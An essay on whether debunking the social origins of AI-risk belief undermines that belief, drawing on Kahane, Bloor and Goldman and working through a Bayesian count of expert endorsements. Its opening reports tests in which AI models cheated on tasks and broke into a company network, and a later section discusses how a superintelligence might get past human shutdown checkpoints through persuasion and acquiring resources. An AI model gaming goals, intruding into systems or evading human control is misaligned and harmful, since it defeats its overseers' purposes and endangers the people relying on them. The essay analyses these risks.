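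Cheating is a small-scale version of the behaviour Wiener and Russell described, in which a machine meets the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. LeCun could reply that the differences in cheating rates between models support him, because they suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating if they try. But the model that cheated least still did so in 0.8% of runs, and it was one of the two that broke into the network every time. Neither test shows a system trying to escape human control, but they make two parts of the argument, that AI can have dangerous abilities and that its goals can come out wrong, much harder to dismiss as science fiction than they were ten years ago.

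Hendrycks co-founded Gray Swan, so it isn't independent of the movement, and the British institute has recruited from the field of AI safety. These ties matter less for a test than for an opinion, because a sceptic with access to the models can repeat the test.

None of this evidence existed when the concern first won recognition. In 2016 the best examples of a machine pursuing the wrong goal were programs like one that drove in circles in a boat-racing game to collect points instead of finishing the race. Russell, and the researchers who put the chance of disaster at 5% that year, were judging an argument about machines that nobody had built. The critics are right that observing dangerous AI systems can't have persuaded people before 2017.

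## Does explaining where a belief came from show that it is false?

The first people to worry about AI had no dangerous systems to observe, so something else must have convinced them. Even if the critics are right about what it was, and every early believer was a transhumanist, a grantee, a recruit or an executive with shares to sell, it doesn't follow that AI isn't dangerous.

Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) defines it as arguing for a conclusion solely from the origin of a claim. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives an absurd example. Some people have suggested that Karl Marx had hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing, and that his views on alienation came from it. Even if they are right, the diagnosis doesn't show whether factory work alienates people. To reject Marx's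 theory, a critic has to find a flaw in his reasons for it.

### When an origin does matter

Still, a belief's origin is sometimes a good reason to reject it. If a man decides what to believe by tossing a coin, nobody should take his word for it. Kahane calls such a process "off track" because it has no connection with the truth. He says a debunking argument needs two premises: that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and that this process is off track. If both are true and the person knows it, she has no justification for keeping the belief. Kahane writes mainly about evolution and moral beliefs, but he thinks debunking arguments on any subject have this form.

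The cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, imagines believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and also supports it, since parents seldom call a girl Owen. But if Tom's family called every child Owen, the name would be no evidence of the baby's sex, and White would believe the baby was a boy whether it was or not. A debunking argument works when the process behind a belief would likewise have produced it whether or not it was true.

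Whether a belief is reasonable depends on how reliable the process that produced it is in general. A woman who posts a letter on Monday believes on Friday that it has arrived, and she would believe this even if the post office had lost it. Her belief is still reasonable, because the post office loses very few letters.

The first premise is harder to establish than critics usually assume, because every belief has some irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been a better musician, Kahane writes, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. A critic has to show that the off-track cause excluded any influence that would have led the person towards the truth. Even then, the person may have found better support for the belief since. Marx's skin disease might have made him look for evidence of alienation, and he might have found some. So the critic also has to show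 that the believers never found good reasons later, or that the same bias determined which reasons they accepted.

### Putting the four explanations to the test

The ideology explanation most weakens the early forecasts. Transhumanists in the 1990s badly wanted AGI, and many of them would probably have expected it soon whether or not anyone could build it, so their confidence was poor evidence at the time that AGI was near. Their fear is harder to debunk by pointing to ideology, because Yudkowsky held much the same worldview before and after he became afraid. He may have reasoned badly, but a critic has to examine his reasoning to show that.

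The explanation has more force against longtermist values. Kahane thinks debunking matters most where people run out of reasons and rely on intuition, as they often do in ethics. The judgement that possible future people outweigh everyone now alive rests partly on such intuitions. Critics can fairly ask whether people who grew up dreaming of galactic civilisations would find that judgement obvious even if it were wrong.

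But someone can debunk the opposite intuition too. Kahane discusses the philosopher Joshua Greene's suggestion that we feel so little for faraway children because our ancestors could never have met them. Evolution might explain our indifference to people in the distant future in the same way. Kahane worries that this kind of argument has no natural stopping point, because evolution also explains why we care about anybody. Besides, discrediting a value judgement doesn't change the forecast, since the number of people who might live later doesn't affect whether a machine would kill the people alive now.

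Patronage makes a belief unreliable only when money determines the answers as well as the questions. NASA pays for telescopes that look for asteroids near Earth, so patronage explains much of what anyone knows about them, but the funding doesn't make the telescopes record asteroids that aren't there. Some work on AI risk is similar. Open Philanthropy, for instance, paid for the write-up of a forecasting tournament that challenged its own views. But if a donor hires ten people because they are already alarmed, their alarm adds no evidence about the risk. Critics therefore need to show, grant by grant, that money determined the findings. The best evidence that it sometimes affects them is still Cremer and Kemp's account of colleagues who feared offending the funders.

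The movement explanation works best as a debunking argument because agreement within a group can result from who joins it. Kahane illustrates this with a case from philosophy. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and most philosophers take our reluctance to plug in as proof that pleasure isn't all that matters. Tim Mulgan points out that many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of them become professional philosophers, so the consensus may only reflect who stayed in the field. Similarly, students who find AI risk silly don't apply for alignment fellowships, so alignment researchers would mostly agree about the danger whether or not it was real.

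This selection effect makes the researchers' agreement weaker evidence, but it doesn't weaken the argument they agree on. Selection happens in every field. People who doubt that germs cause disease, for example, rarely become microbiologists. But microbiologists can point to vaccines that would have failed if they were wrong, and critics are right to ask alignment researchers for comparable evidence.

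If an executive would warn of catastrophe just for the publicity, as the interest explanation holds, the warning is not evidence that the risk is real. Nobody has shown that such warnings are profitable, but a cautious reader can still ignore what chief executives say about extinction, and should then also ignore executives who say that AI is safe. The case for AI risk loses little without the executives' warnings, because Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote.

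### The symmetry rule

The sociologist David Bloor's symmetry rule, set out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*, requires sociologists to explain true and false beliefs with the same types of cause. He wanted to stop people from explaining their opponents' beliefs by interests and their own by the evidence. Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, lists the rule as one of four tenets of Bloor's programme. The others require explanations to be causal, to be impartial about which beliefs are true, and to apply to sociology itself. The symmetry rule doesn't imply that all beliefs are equally true.

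Kusch's main example is the historian Steven Shapin's study of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists thought that the mind had between 27 and 35 faculties, each with its own organ in the brain, and that they could judge the size of these organs from the shape of the skull. Shapin argued that the rising middle class liked this theory partly because it suited their interests. For instance, having so many separate faculties made a greater division of labour look natural. But phrenologists were also the first to recognise that the brain's grey and white matter have different functions. The same class interest encouraged this true belief and the false one about skulls, so people could only tell which was true by examining brains, not by studying the Edinburgh middle class.

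The circles that produced the idea of AI risk have a similar record. Some of Lanier's colleagues expected computers to master matter and life by about 2020, which didn't happen. Yudkowsky, who shared many of their hopes, expected it to be hard to give a machine the right goal, and researchers now regularly see small versions of that problem. David Papineau, one of the philosophers Kusch discusses, argues that social causes would make science as a whole unreliable only if scientists' beliefs had no other causes.

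The symmetry rule also applies to people who aren't afraid of AI. Andreessen's investments give him a reason to play down the danger, and the AI ethics community has one too, because it competes with AI safety researchers. Neither fact shows that the danger is real. Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015) asks how often people who disagree can rationally keep their own beliefs by attributing bias to the other side. A person who does this needs some reason to think she is less biased than the other side. Kahane likewise thinks debunkers should first rule out a similar influence on their own belief.

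Philosophers disagree about how far to take symmetry. In the early twentieth century the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, while his rival Felix Ehrenhaft thought he had found smaller charges. Bloor argued that the electron couldn't explain their disagreement, because it had acted on both men. The philosopher Tim Lewens replied with an example in which Jim goes into a cave and sees Bigfoot while John sleeps outside. Jim now believes that Bigfoot is in the cave and John doesn't, and Bigfoot is plainly part of the reason they differ.

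Hinton and LeCun's disagreement is more like Millikan and Ehrenhaft's. Hinton and LeCun both know the same kinds of AI system very well, so it makes sense to ask how temperament, employers and friends affected them, as long as one asks about both. But someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 and someone who has watched a model break into a company network are more like John and Jim. An explanation of their disagreement that left out what the model did would miss the main cause.

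### An acronym for the critics

One essayist has replied by tracing the origins of the critics' own ideas. *The Great Idolatry*, which its author announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the word "R9PRESENTATIONALism" for 23 characteristics of the thinking behind opposition to TESCREAL, from "relational" to "localist". According to the essay, this thinking began with Catholic attacks on Calvinism during the Reformation, then supposedly passed through aristocratic opponents of the French Revolution and through the arts to the activists of the 1960s. The author identifies with the left and admits to not being an expert.

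The essay begins by answering the charge that TESCREAL is a religion in disguise with "so what?" The author says that most people who make the charge have nothing against religion in general. If religious ancestry did discredit a view, it might discredit theirs as well. This is a fair argument about consistency, and it doesn't commit the genetic fallacy.

The rest of the essay comes close to committing it. The author compares the role of the TESCREAL label to that of Satan in the Abrahamic faiths, and stresses that the critics' ideas began as a defence of "throne and altar". By the author's own standard, the right response is again "so what?" The author never quite argues that these ancestors make Gebru and Torres wrong, but readers who already dislike the two critics will probably draw that conclusion. Bloor's book also contains a case study connecting the dispute between the philosophers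 Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn with Enlightenment and Romantic ideologies. Under his rule, that history does not settle whether Popper or Kuhn was right.

The essay's causal story is also weaker than the one it answers. Gebru and Torres can show that Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' mailing list, but the essay gives no comparable evidence that Gebru took anything from the Jesuits. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men. Readers can understand from these results why they objected, without a history of the Reformation, and other researchers can repeat the test.

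### Ten endorsements or one?

Debunking arguments mostly affect how much weight we should give other people's opinions. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 2% chance that AI risk is real. Suppose an expert has, say, a 30% chance of endorsing the concern if it is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. To update on an endorsement, the reader converts 2% into odds of 2 to 98, multiplies the odds by 1.5, and converts the result back into a probability. Each further independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5 again.

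| Endorsements | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that all repeat one source | 1.5 | about 3% |
| Five independent | 7.6 | about 13% |
| Ten independent | 57.7 | about 54% |

The same ten names can therefore leave the reader almost where she started or make her think the danger more likely than not. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If X is the guru, Y is a follower and H is the claim, the combined likelihood ratio is:

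[P(X endorses, if H) ÷ P(X endorses, if not H)] × [P(Y endorses, if X does and H) ÷ P(Y endorses, if X does and not H)]

A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The bracket also equals 1 if Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether H is true or false. Y's agreement is evidence for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false.

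Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that followers choose whom to follow. If a good engineer defers to Russell after reading his work closely, her choice is some evidence that he is reliable, and much stronger evidence than the choice of a student who defers to whoever runs the campus reading group.

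Most real endorsers are more independent than the guru's followers but less independent than ten strangers. Goldman allows that someone who hears an argument from another person can still add evidence by looking for flaws the first person missed. Hinton and Bengio had both known the argument for years before recent AI systems changed their minds, so their endorsements are at least partly independent. If the first of ten endorsements has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and each of the others has a ratio of 1.1, the reader's probability ends up at about 7%.

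The same discount applies to sceptics. If ten independent experts reject AI risk, each with a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 1.5, they lower the reader's estimate from 54% to 2%. If all ten are repeating LeCun, they lower it only to about 44%. Readers may be tempted to apply the discount to only one side. Suppose two readers start at 2% and hear the same ten worried experts and ten unworried ones. The reader who counts the worried experts as one voice and the unworried ones as ten ends up at about 0.05%, while the reader who does the reverse ends up at 44%.

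### Checking the argument instead of the speaker

Goldman distinguishes judging an argument by its premises and logic from using the way people argue to work out who is the better expert. The first method doesn't require any view about who is speaking.

Swoboda and colleagues do this with what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, the argument that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They could decline to build it, keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues answer that the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists aren't promising, because it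 would by definition be far better than people at persuasion and planning. It could get resources by making money on financial markets, for example.

Their reply relies heavily on the definition. A very persuasive machine still needs somebody to run the power stations, so a defender of the checkpoints could say that people would keep some control for years. Who is right depends on how quickly machines could take over that work and how easily they could manipulate the people doing it. Knowing that one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, or that Schmidt made his fortune at Google, doesn't help answer those questions.

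Most people can't check every premise, however, so they have to trust somebody, and the critics can help them decide how much. A voter who learns that a think tank, its funder and a senator's AI adviser all belong to the same network should count them as fewer than three independent sources.

The critics can also raise questions that believers have neglected. Cremer and Kemp, for example, ask whose values determine what counts as an existential catastrophe.

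Origins also help to explain priorities. Two people who agree about the size of the danger may still donate to different causes because their values differ, and their histories may well explain that difference. DAIR's question about AGI is also about motives, and evidence about people's beliefs and backers is the right kind to answer it.

But as Kahane points out, a debunking argument that shows someone has no good reason to believe a claim doesn't provide a reason to believe the opposite. In the example above, a critic who completely discredited all ten endorsements would only bring the reader back to 2%. To lower the estimate further, the critic would need an argument about machines, which Cegłowski and LeCun have tried to give.
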